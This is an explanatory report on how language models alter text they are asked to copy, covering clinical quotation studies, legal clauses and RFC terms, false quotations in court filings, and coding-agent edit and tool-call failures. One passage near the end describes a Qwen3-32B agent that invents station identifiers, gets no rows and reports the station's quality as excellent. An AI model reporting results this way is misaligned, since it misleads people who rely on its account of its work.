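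For each question, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the relevant guideline sections once, and every model received the same sections in its prompt, so differences between the models cannot come from searching. Each model was instructed to answer in two or three short sentences, with a marker after each claim containing a section's identifier and a short passage copied verbatim from that section.

Software then looked for each quotation in the section that the model had cited. It accepted exact, normalised and *elided* matches. Normalised matches differed only in details such as letter case or spacing. Elided matches contained an ellipsis, and the pieces on either side appeared in the section in the same order. The software ignored pieces shorter than ten characters and required at least two others.

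The rule for ellipses is risky because it allows omissions that reverse the meaning. If a lease reads "The tenant may not sublet the flat", the quotation "The tenant may ... sublet the flat" would pass. But matches with ellipses were rare, and a reader can at least see that words are missing.

| Model | Exact (%) | Normalised (%) | Elided (%) | No match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
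| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.6 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.0 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
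| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.7 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 33.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 31.0 |

Three small models at the bottom of the table account for most of the failures. The other 11 wrote about 8,600 quotations, and roughly 1.4% of these had no match. That rate may overstate how often they changed the wording, because an accurate quotation with the wrong section identifier also fails.

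Gemini 3.8 Flash copied all 682 of its quotations exactly, but a model that altered about one in 230 quotations would still have roughly a 5% chance of a perfect run that long. Its quotations were also short, averaging 194 characters, so they provide little evidence of how accurately it would copy several pages.

### Exact words that do not support the claim

An accurate quotation can still be poor evidence for a claim, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether each claim's quotations supported everything in it. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one matching quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them and partly supported almost all of the others.

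In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should receive advice about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The quotation offered as support gives the dose and purpose but not when to start, so a doctor who relied on it to check the answer could not confirm the timing. The answer has *partial support*, and the start time is an *unsupported addition*.

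A claim can also be stronger than its quotation. If the guideline were only that doctors "may consider" aspirin, but the model wrote that the patient "should" take it, this would count as *strength inflation* in the study, even if the model copied the quotation exactly. Of the 401 quoted claims by Opus 5 that lacked full support, 40 had this fault and 347 had unsupported additions.

Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had received. In a further test, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched those sections for passages supporting the added details, and software confirmed that the passages were there.

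| Model | Claims with a matching quotation (%) | Claims fully supported (%) | Fully supported after the search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Opus 5 usually erred by quoting too little, and invention was much less common. Long sentences made the problem worse. The model's quotations fully supported 59.3% of quoted claims under 25 words, but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. Sentence length is only part of the explanation, since GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 5 at every length.

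The instructions probably contributed too, because they specified a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, the share of fully supported claims for Opus 5 rose from 37.1% in the main results to 54.0%. Some of that rise may be chance, because 37.1% was the lowest of three runs with the original instructions. The other two gave 43.4% and 43.2%, and the improvement over the average of all three is about 13 percentage points.

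Asking for fuller quotations reduced the share of claims with a matching quotation from 36.3% to 21.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, a weak copier, partly because the model attached quotations to fewer claims. The share hardly changed for most of the larger models.

Judging whether a quotation supports a claim is less clear-cut than matching strings. DeepSeek V4 Flash made the judgements, and two researchers independently checked 70 of them without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it about 90% of the time. Whenever a researcher disagreed with the model, the researcher was more generous, and each raised four or five of the 30 partial verdicts to full support, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than the published ones. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, produced lower rates for every model. All three AI judges still rated well under half of the claims that Opus 5 had backed with a quotation as fully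 supported.

### Why the news and clinical results differ

In the clinical study, most models failed to match the source in fewer than 3% of their quotations. In the news study, 12% of the answers with quotations had significant problems. Some of this gap comes from the counting. GPT-5.4 wrote 960 quotations in the clinical study, or about 4.3 per question, and 2.6% of them had no match. If those failures fell at random, the share of its answers with at least one would be

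$$1-(1-0.026)^{4.3} \approx 11\%$$

which is close to the news figure. The true share would be lower if failures clustered in a few answers. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no failures, would score zero by either method.

The two studies also counted different errors. The clinical software would accept the "balanced and fair" quotation, because the words are in the source and the software did not check who said them. It would reject a quotation with a wrong word that changed nothing important, though a journalist would probably accept it. Both would reject Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's statement.

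Retrieval probably matters more. The clinical models had the source text in their context and only had to copy from it. The news assistants had to search the web, and the study does not show what text each search returned. An assistant might have found only a short extract, or another outlet's version of a quotation, and filled in the rest from memory. In that case, a wrong quotation does not show that the model miscopied its source.

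The instructions also differed. The clinical prompt demanded verbatim passages and told the models never to make a claim without a real quotation to support it. The news questions asked the assistants to use a broadcaster's reporting but did not ask for exact quotations. By Edwards's account, the Ars Technica case combined the two situations, because ChatGPT had the whole text but he had asked it about something else.

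The clinical study also used newer models, mostly with their reasoning set to high. Given the same sections and instructions, GPT-4.1 mini copied 55.8% of its quotations exactly and GPT-5 mini copied 96.7%. Some of that difference could be because GPT-4.1 mini was the only model in the study that does not reason before answering. Newer models also don't always copy more accurately, as GPT-5.4 mini copied only 88.5% exactly. But the weakest models failed on about a third of their quotations even when they were given the source text, so the age of the news assistants' models probably contributed to their errors.

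The kind of text may also matter. Guidelines use standard phrases in formal modern prose, while people in the news speak informally and use striking words, such as "savage", that a model could easily replace with a more common one. Neither study tested this, and neither varied retrieval or the demand for verbatim wording on its own. Giving the news assistants the full text of each article, with and without an instruction to quote exactly, would show how many of their mistakes were copying errors.

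## What happens to legal clauses and specifications, where one word can change a duty?

When Perplexity changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", readers still got the gist of the complaint. In a contract, a smaller change can cost someone a right, because lawyers choose some words for the duty they create and give others a special definition. Take this invented clause:

> The Supplier shall use best efforts to deliver the Equipment and the Manual within 10 Business Days, except where clause 9 applies.

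Suppose the contract defines "Equipment" as certain machines together with their spare parts, and clause 9 excuses delays caused by strikes. Each of these changes leaves a sentence that reads well:

| Change | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| "should" for "shall" | The duty becomes a recommendation |
| "or" for "and" | Delivering the Manual alone is enough |
| "reasonable efforts" for "best efforts" | The Supplier does not have to try as hard |
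| "machines" for "Equipment" | The spare parts are no longer included |
| Exception left out | A strike no longer excuses late delivery |

Changing "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts" has the least certain effect, because courts disagree about how far the two standards differ. But a buyer who bargained for "best efforts" can no longer argue that the wording requires more than reasonable efforts. Replacing "shall" with "must" would probably leave the duty unchanged.

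Ordinary synonyms can also have different legal definitions. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) point out in *JUDGEBERT* that under Quebec law an automobile must have mechanical power, while a vehicle can be human-powered. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping the two words in an insurance policy could add or remove cover for bicycles.

Checking modal verbs such as "shall", "must" and "may" would catch only some of these changes. In one example from *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of deliberately altered contracts, "will comply with all applicable employment laws" becomes "shall make reasonable efforts to comply". The commitment is weaker even though "shall" is at least as strong as "will".

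### Requirement words in technical standards

Contracts often leave courts to decide what "shall" requires, whereas internet standards define it. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) fixes the meanings of such words for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of these standards. Engineers usually call the document RFC 2119.

| Words | Meaning |
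|---|---|
| MUST, REQUIRED, SHALL | An absolute requirement |
| MUST NOT, SHALL NOT | An absolute prohibition |
| SHOULD, RECOMMENDED | Valid reasons may exist to ignore the item, but only after weighing the full implications |
| SHOULD NOT, NOT RECOMMENDED | Valid reasons may exist to do it anyway, with the same care |
| MAY, OPTIONAL | A free choice |

Other organisations adopt these definitions by citing the document, as Northwestern University's *Requirement Levels* does.

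Suppose a specification contains the sentence "The client MUST check the server's certificate." If MUST becomes SHOULD in a copy, a programmer could find a reason to skip the check and still claim to follow the specification. Changing MUST to SHALL would make no difference, because RFC 2119 gives the two words the same meaning. Whether a substitution is safe depends on definitions that may be many pages away or in another document.

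RFC 8174, which updated RFC 2119 in 2017, limits the special meanings of words such as "MUST" to their capitalised forms. A model that changes "MUST" to "must" therefore removes the defined meaning, and a normalised match that ignores letter case would still accept the result.

### False quotations in court filings

Most contracts and many specifications are private, so a bad copy rarely comes to public notice. Court filings get more scrutiny, because an opponent has every reason to check them. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, sorts the errors into three main categories:

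- *Fabricated*: the case, law or document does not exist.
- *False quotes*: the quoted words do not appear in the source.
- *Misrepresented*: the source exists but does not support what the filing claims.

One decision can fall into all three categories. *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, is listed as involving ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. A substantial minority involve false quotations. Of the 50 newest entries on 30 May 2026, Charlotin had marked 14 for false quotations, and in four of those he listed no other fault. Forty-two of the 50 involved something fabricated, usually a case. The 50 decisions span only 11 days, so the 28% with false quotations is a rough guide to the rest of the database.

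The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert writes that Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and that he does not consider the total especially high. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, though, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many false quotations go unnoticed. Many small changes of wording are probably missing from it, since a case that doesn't exist is much easier to spot than one wrong word in a real quotation.

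In court decisions, as in the assistants' answers about the news, it can be hard to tell paraphrase from invention. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, Delaware judge Lori Will (2025) examined a motion by a self-represented man. The motion attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a real decision, but that decision was about an arrest warrant for contempt. Will searched a large database of American case law and found the sentence only in the motion. She suspected the man had used generative AI. He replied that some of the quotations were "paraphrased rather than verbatim" but that the principles were relevant.

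Invention is a better explanation than paraphrase drift. This would have been drift if he had been right, but Will found that the cases did not support the principles either. A ruling about an arrest warrant is an unlikely source for a paraphrase about discovery, the process in which each side obtains evidence from the other.

In a later case before the same judge, a lawyer had used AI to revise a brief, which looks more like a copying task. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, recounts that the opposing side found fabricated quotations in the brief. The lawyer then filed a correction that deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The correction still cited one decision, about the use of company money for personal benefit, for a general statement about fiduciaries that the decision does not contain.

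Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft and condense arguments, and that the court ordered him to pay $2,500. The tool may have altered correct quotations from an earlier draft while shortening it, or it may have invented the quotations. Only the earlier drafts could show which happened.

A model asked to correct false quotations can also fail. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the rulings or misrepresented them.

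None of these cases establishes that a model had the ruling in its context and reworded it. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that only 34 even identified the tool. Products that retrieve legal documents before answering also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products, but these rates are for whole answers and do not show how often a quotation was wrong.

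### Extracting clauses from contracts

Controlled studies avoid this uncertainty by giving the model the contract. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) used 510 commercial contracts in which experts had marked 41 kinds of clause. Four models had to extract each kind of clause or report that it was absent, with three runs per contract. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each extraction with the passage the experts had marked. It checked numbers, dates, modal verbs, negation and exceptions, and judged whether the content was right.

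The table gives the percentage of correctly detected clauses whose content the judge marked as wrong.

| Model | Numbers | Obligations and rights | Facts such as party names | Dates and periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.5 | 67.3 | 36.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.3 | 64.8 | 44.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8 | 69.1 | 39.3 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 73.6 | 46.9 | 35.1 |

The contrast between obligations and dates is the most reliable, because obligations cover 27 kinds of clause and dates cover six, while numbers cover five and facts three. The contrast also makes sense, because a date is short, whereas an obligation may include a modal verb, an exception and limits on what it covers, all of which must be preserved.

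These error rates are far higher than those for quotations from clinical guidelines, where most models misquoted the source less than 3% of the time. Poor copying is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Between 62% and 71% of the errors concerned *scope*, meaning what the clause covers. A model can make this error by rewording a limit, or by copying half the clause perfectly and leaving out the half that contains the limit. Other errors, including changed modal verbs and wrong numbers, make up the remaining 29% to 38%.

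Yadav and Gurugubelli also measured whether models tend to add conditions or lose them:

$$\text{Risk Direction Index} = \frac{p_{\text{extra}} - p_{\text{missing}}}{100}$$

Here $p_{\text{extra}}$ is the percentage of wrong extractions that add a condition not in the contract, and $p_{\text{missing}}$ is the percentage that omit one that is. If a model adds conditions in 10% of its wrong extractions and omits them in 25%, its index is −0.15. Two of the tested models had nearly the same overall error rate, about 52%, but indexes of opposite sign. The model that omits conditions is more dangerous for the Supplier in the invented clause, because it could leave out the exception for strikes.

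*The Hidden Structure* (Braun, Lilienbeck and Mentjukov, 2025) set a stricter test using part of the same collection. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered 928 questions about whether a contract contained a particular clause, such as a non-compete or exclusivity clause. If it did, the model had to quote the clause's exact wording. An answer passed only if the quotation was identical to the experts' passage.

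The best result was 79%, from GPT-4.1 with contracts in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. Removing line breaks from the original text, without changing any words, lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 20 percentage points. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, which suggests that scoring did not cause the drop, even if the reference passages kept their line breaks. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, which sets a model's general task, and telling the model to expect structured text raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 10 to 13 points.

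The 79% also doesn't measure how often models copy exactly, because a correct "No" requires no copying and a perfect copy of the wrong sentence counts as a failure. To isolate rewording, a study could mark where each clause begins and ends, ask for an exact copy, and compare the results with those from the usual extraction task.

### Restating and editing

People also ask models to put contracts and policies into plainer language. The wording is meant to change, so the question is whether the duty stays the same. The most detailed evidence comes from science and medicine, where words such as "may" mark how certain a claim is. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini judged which version expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original.

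When asked only to paraphrase, the models changed the expressed certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of the scientific sentences and 24.3% to 38.3% of the medical ones. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. In one case, a radiologist had offered a lung disease as a possible explanation, and Qwen3-8B presented it as the definite cause. Larger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 27.4% of its medical paraphrases, almost the same rate as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

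The exact percentages depend on a subjective judgement. When the researchers asked 129 people to compare some of the same pairs, the participants often disagreed. But GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the group's average view more closely than a typical participant did, so the general pattern is credible.

Telling the models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases in certainty, but someone relying on a single sentence could still be misled about how certain the original was.

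The results may not carry over to law. In a scientific paper "may" usually expresses doubt, while in a contract it often gives permission, so a bias towards certainty does not imply that models will change "may" to "shall". Models could instead soften duties if they use fewer words of obligation when restating a policy. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that models used words such as "must", "should" and "have to" less often than people in four collections of writing. In student essays, GPT-4o used them 25.3 times per 10,000 words, and the students used them 52.9 times. But the models in that study were composing new text, with no source to preserve.

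Beauchemin and colleagues tested legal text with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model simplified 297 French passages from Quebec insurance forms, and five law students scored each version from 1 to 10 on how well it preserved the legal meaning. The students deducted a point for each invented fact, omission, inconsistent term or contradiction.

The students agreed on a score only about 26% of the time, and two of the five were much stricter than the others. They saw each passage without the rest of the contract, which must have made scoring harder. Still, if trained readers cannot agree whether a simplified clause keeps its meaning, someone who needs the original duty has good reason to insist on the original words. A change to a defined term could also go unmarked. Under the marking scheme, replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout would not count as an inconsistent term, although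 the two words have different legal meanings. A student would have to notice the change in meaning and mark it as another kind of error.

When users ask for an edit, they want one part changed and everything else left alone. No controlled study seems to have measured how often models alter the other clauses when they edit a contract, or how often they change requirement words when they revise a statute, a company policy or a software specification. Such a study would be easy to score. Researchers could, for example, ask a model to change a delivery date and then compare every other character with the original.

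Until someone does this, there is no sound basis for estimating what percentage of AI-edited contracts contain altered duties. The extraction and paraphrasing results still justify checking the original before relying on a model's version of a clause, especially its exceptions and limits. For software, this check has to happen before anyone builds from the new text. If a revised specification has SHOULD where the original had MUST, programmers may write both the program and its tests from the weaker version, and the program will pass those tests even if it doesn't meet the original requirement.

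## How do inexact copies break code edits and tool calls?

A coding agent is a language model that does programming tasks by calling tools, such as tools for reading and editing files. The software around the model, called the *harness*, runs each tool and puts the result into the model's context. Many agents edit files by *search and replace*, in which the model writes out the old text and the new text, and the harness looks for the old text in the file. The harness therefore compares the model's copy with the source before it changes anything.

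The edit tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) requires the text being replaced to match the file byte for byte, including spaces and line endings. That text must occur only once in the file, unless the model sets the tool to replace every occurrence. The harness also rejects the edit if the model has not read the whole file, or if something else has changed the file since the model read it.

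Suppose a file contains this line, misspelling included, and a user asks for a wait of 60 seconds:

```
MAX_WAIT = 30  # seconds to wait for reciept
```

1. The model reads the file, which puts the line into its context.
2. It calls the edit tool. As the old text it writes `MAX_WAIT = 30  # seconds to wait for receipt`, and as the new text it writes the same line with 60 in place of 30.
3. The harness finds no match, because the file has "reciept". It leaves the file alone and returns an error. In OpenCode, a coding agent whose tools *AT-AT* (2026) reproduces, the message is "oldString not found in content".
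4. The model usually reads the file again and retries.

The miscopy delays the edit and does no damage. However, the harness checks only the old text. If the model copies the old text correctly on its second attempt but still writes "receipt" in the new text, the edit goes through and corrects the comment, though no one asked for that. The model could change a name or a number in the same way on any line it repeats in both texts.

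When an agent rewrites a whole file, the harness has no old text to compare, so it saves an altered constant without an error. If the program still runs, nothing reveals the change. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) suggests which details are at risk. The experimenters gave Claude Opus 4.6 code with planted faults, including misleading names and shortened constants such as 6.283 for 2π. In readable code, the model replaced the misleading names in every test but kept the shortened constants. Its task was to make obscure code clearer, so the new names were not copying errors. In an ordinary rewrite, however, the same renaming could break other files that still use the old names.

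Harness designers can also loosen the search so that small mistakes don't block an edit. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine kinds of match in turn. Several ignore differences in spacing, but one looks for a block with the right first and last lines and accepts a similarity score of 0.5 for the rest. This saves a retry when the model has miscopied a line in the middle, but it also lets the model's version of that line overwrite the real one.

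Even an exact copy can cause a silent error if the same text occurs more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) derived 97 edits from known correct answers, so every copy was exact. With search and replace, 11 of them still produced the wrong result because the software changed the first occurrence instead of the intended one. The agent in *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) also changes the first match, which the paper names as one source of the agent's failures.

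### How often edits fail

Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* gives the most useful figures from real use. Sweep makes a coding agent for JetBrains code editors. About 13% of the agent's search-and-replace edits failed, compared with under 1% of its calls to tools that read or search files. In 77% of the failed edits, the text to be replaced was not in the file. These failures made up about 10% of all search-and-replace edits, but many were not caused by miscopying.

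Sweep describes a user renaming `num_points` to `points` while the agent is preparing an edit. The model then supplies an exact copy of a line that no longer exists. A less obvious version turned out to be common. Claude models tend to put spaces on otherwise blank lines, and JetBrains editors delete those spaces when they save a file. The deletion wasn't in the model's context, so when the model later edited its own code, it copied the spaces exactly and the harness found no match.

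Sweep fixed this by deleting the spaces from the new text before inserting it, and from the conversation record, so that the model's context matched the file. The error rate fell from 13% to 8%. If the change affected only edits whose old text wasn't found in the file, those fell from about 10% of edits to about 5%, so roughly half of the apparent miscopies were accurate copies of text that an editor had changed. The remaining 5% includes edits to files that users had changed by hand, so the true rate of miscopying in Sweep's data is probably lower.

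Controlled tests show a large difference between strong and weak models. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) counted failed edits on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. It compared ordinary search and replace with a tool that lets the model name the function or class to change, so it doesn't have to copy the old code.

| Model | Failed edits per task, search and replace | Failed edits per task, by name | Tasks solved, search and replace (%) | Tasks solved, by name (%) |
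|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.13 | 0.25 | 60.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.91 | 1.09 | 19.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.91 | 0.22 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 13.0 |

These counts include both missing and repeated old text, so they don't measure miscopying alone. They suggest that failed edits seldom stop a strong model from finishing. GPT-5 made 88% fewer failed edits with the new tool but solved only 1.2 percentage points more tasks. GPT-5-nano gained far more, mainly because it ended fewer tasks without producing any edit, 36 with the new tool compared with 233 with search and replace. The new system also changed how models read code, so the gains don't all come from the edits.

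An agent can also get stuck repeating a failed edit. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) examined 4,000 agent runs on the same bug reports. In one run, the agent issued 183 search-and-replace commands on a single file and reached its spending limit without a successful edit. Across the runs, edits repeatedly failed because the text to be replaced was not found in the file, especially in runs that did not fix the bug. The paper attributes these failures to formatting and "minor text differences", but does not report how many each caused.

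Some edits fail because the model returns them in the wrong order. When Cline's developers tested the coding agent on real user scenarios, many models returned search-and-replace blocks out of sequence, and the software could not apply them. Cline's *Improving Diff Edits by 10%* reports that accepting the blocks in any order, together with prompts and formats suited to each model, raised the success rate of edits by over 10% on average.

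### Hashline edits

The security researcher Can Bölük, writing as _can1357 (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, argued that models should not have to reproduce the old text in the first place. Bölük maintains a variant of Pi, an open-source coding agent. In its *hashline* format, the harness shows the model every line with a number and a *hash*, a short code that software computes from the line's text:

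```
1:a3|MAX_WAIT = 30  # seconds to wait for reciept
```

To replace the line, the model then sends the harness only the label `1:a3` and the new text. If someone has edited the line in the meantime, its hash will almost certainly differ and the harness will reject the edit. A two-character hash like this has 256 possible values, so about one changed line in 256 would keep its old hash by chance.

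To test hashline, Bölük took files from React, a widely used JavaScript library, and planted small bugs such as a swapped operator or a missing early return. Sixteen models each attempted 180 repairs three times in each of three formats: hashline, search and replace, and *patch*, in which the model writes removed and added lines in a special notation. Patch was the worst format for nearly every model. Hashline did at least as well as search and replace for most models, and the weakest models gained the most.

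The best-known result is that Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7% with patch to 68.3% with hashline. Patch is a notation that OpenAI's coding agent uses and that other companies' models may have had little training on, so this result is weak evidence of how much copying old text lowers scores. Hashline's advantage over search and replace was much smaller. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with hashline, about 5 percentage points more than with the best existing format.

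A programmer who writes as nwyin tried to confirm the result with three models and three programming languages. nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, reports scores from 20 tasks per model and language, with one attempt at each. Added up across the three models, they come to this:

| Language | Tasks solved with search and replace (of 60) | Tasks solved with hashline (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 50 | 41 |
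| TypeScript | 48 | 48 |
| Rust | 45 | 47 |

The formats performed about equally well except in Python, where the gap of nine tasks could still be chance. Gemini 3 Flash did worse with hashline here, though it had done better with it in Bölük's test. The two tests differ in several ways. For example, according to nwyin, Bölük's agent also received automatic error reports about its code, which give a model a reason to retry. Neither result settles which format is better in general, but people continue to use hashline. For instance, *pi-better-edit* (rianico, 2026), an add-on for Pi, gives each line a four-character hash and never accepts an approximate match.

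In the replication, 20 of 134 search-and-replace edits failed. One had stray spaces at the end of a line. About eight included line numbers in the old text, perhaps because the harness displays files with numbered lines. The other 11 or so contained what nwyin calls "completely hallucinated content". nwyin concluded that models either reproduce the source exactly or write something completely different, with hardly any near misses.

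If that is right, a model very rarely makes small substitutions such as "must" for "shall" when it copies code to edit it. Finding none in 134 edits would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. As evidence, nwyin points out that a looser search never found a match for a failed edit, but that search ignored only differences in spacing and variant characters, so an old text with one wrong word would still have failed. The case against near misses therefore depends on one person's sorting of about 11 failures. It also conflicts with the "minor text differences" in the study of 4,000 runs, although that study used other models.

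The search text is also easy to copy because it is usually a few lines of ordinary code that the model has just read, and a model that has trouble with one line can choose another. The harness never compares the parts of the new text that should stay unchanged with the file, so both programmers' tests would have counted an edit with a substitution there as successful unless it broke the repair.

### What a schema can and cannot enforce

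An edit is one kind of *tool call*, in which the model writes the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments. The model often has to copy these values exactly, like a customer number, a file path, a web address or a message that the user wants to send. Each tool has a *schema*, which describes the arguments it accepts and their types.

Software can use the schema in two ways. It can check a finished call and reject a bad one, or it can prevent the model from writing an invalid call in the first place. The second method is *constrained decoding*. At each step, the software works out the set $A$ of tokens that the schema allows next. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

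$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{v \in A} P(v)} \quad \text{for } w \text{ in } A$$

Constrained decoding reliably prevents structural errors in tool calls. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) investigated why two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, often sent invalid calls to Pi's edit tool when older Claude models did not. The new models added fields that the tool doesn't have, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed this way about 20% of the time, but a fresh one-line request never reproduced the problem. Turning on constrained decoding eliminated the invalid fields because the software allowed no further field once the model had finished the new text.

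In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old text and the new text were correct to the byte, so these were not copying errors. Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic trains its models in Claude Code, its own harness, or something very like it. Claude Code silently drops unknown fields and accepts several names for the same argument, so a sloppy call can still complete the task, and training would do little to discourage it. That would explain why newer models got worse at forming these calls while improving at programming, but only Anthropic could confirm it.

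Constrained decoding helps much less with values. In an example from *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a user asked about Serena Williams and the small model Qwen3-4B filled in `player_name` with "Serrena Williams". The schema accepts both spellings because it only requires a string. Constrained decoding divides the probability of every allowed token by the same number, so it doesn't change the odds between the right token and the wrong one.

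*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts tool-call errors by where software can detect them. A schema alone can catch a tool that doesn't exist, an invented or missing argument, and a value that has the wrong type or is out of range. A list of permitted values, such as country codes, would also rule out misspellings. But a schema's author can rarely list every customer or file in advance, and a model can still pick the wrong entry from a list.

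A model can also copy a value correctly but put it in the wrong field. Another user in *Of Errors and Echoes* asked for a five-pound bag of rice, and the model entered 5 as the number of bags.

### How often models miscopy identifiers

No controlled study seems to have measured how often current models miscopy an identifier in a tool call. Benchmarks tend to count such errors together with others. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), for instance, has a single category for calls with the right tool and format but the wrong value, which includes swapped identities, wrong dates, invented values and information that the model failed to extract. Haque and colleagues' lists of long decimals are the closest to a direct test, and many open models failed on them.

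*The Account Number Your LLM Could Not Actually Copy* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports second-hand that a model made about 48 errors per run with UUIDs, which are random-looking identifiers of 32 hexadecimal digits, and about six when small whole numbers replaced them. These figures don't give an error rate without the number of identifiers in each run. It is plausible that UUIDs cause more errors, since a UUID has many more tokens to get wrong than a small whole number.

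According to the same post, a corrupted identifier often still belongs to a real record, so the call goes through for the wrong customer. This is more likely when more of the possible identifiers are in use. A randomly generated UUID has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so one with a wrong digit will almost never match another record, and the lookup will fail visibly. If a shop has issued most of the six-digit customer numbers, a wrong digit will usually produce another customer's number.

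An agent can also mistake a failed lookup for a valid result. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), an agent using the open model Qwen3-32B answered questions about a simulated factory. When asked about the bonding station, whose identifier was S4, it searched for "BOND-1". The search returned no rows, which the agent took to mean that no failures had occurred, so it reported that the station's quality was excellent. Across 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. These were inventions rather than copying errors, but a miscopied identifier would also have returned no rows and could have led to the same report.

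Other arguments fail in their own ways:

- A wrong *file path* causes an error when the agent tries to read the file. When it writes, the tool may simply create a new file in the wrong place. OpenCode's writing tool, as *AT-AT* describes it, even creates any missing folders.
- *Dates and times* invite normalisation. *TAPS* (2025) examined 100 tool calls from each of several models and found that over 25% of GPT-4o's had formatting problems, commonly because the model had changed dates and times into another format. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may do this less.
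- *Quoted text from the user*, such as the wording of an email, has no right answer outside the conversation. The mail program will send a paraphrase as readily as the original.

### Changes made after the model has written the call

When a program receives a wrong value from a tool call, the error may have come from the software between the model and the program. Several pieces of software read the call and write it out again along the way. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often these steps change the call, using 47,828 commands that two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had run on Windows for six developers at one company.

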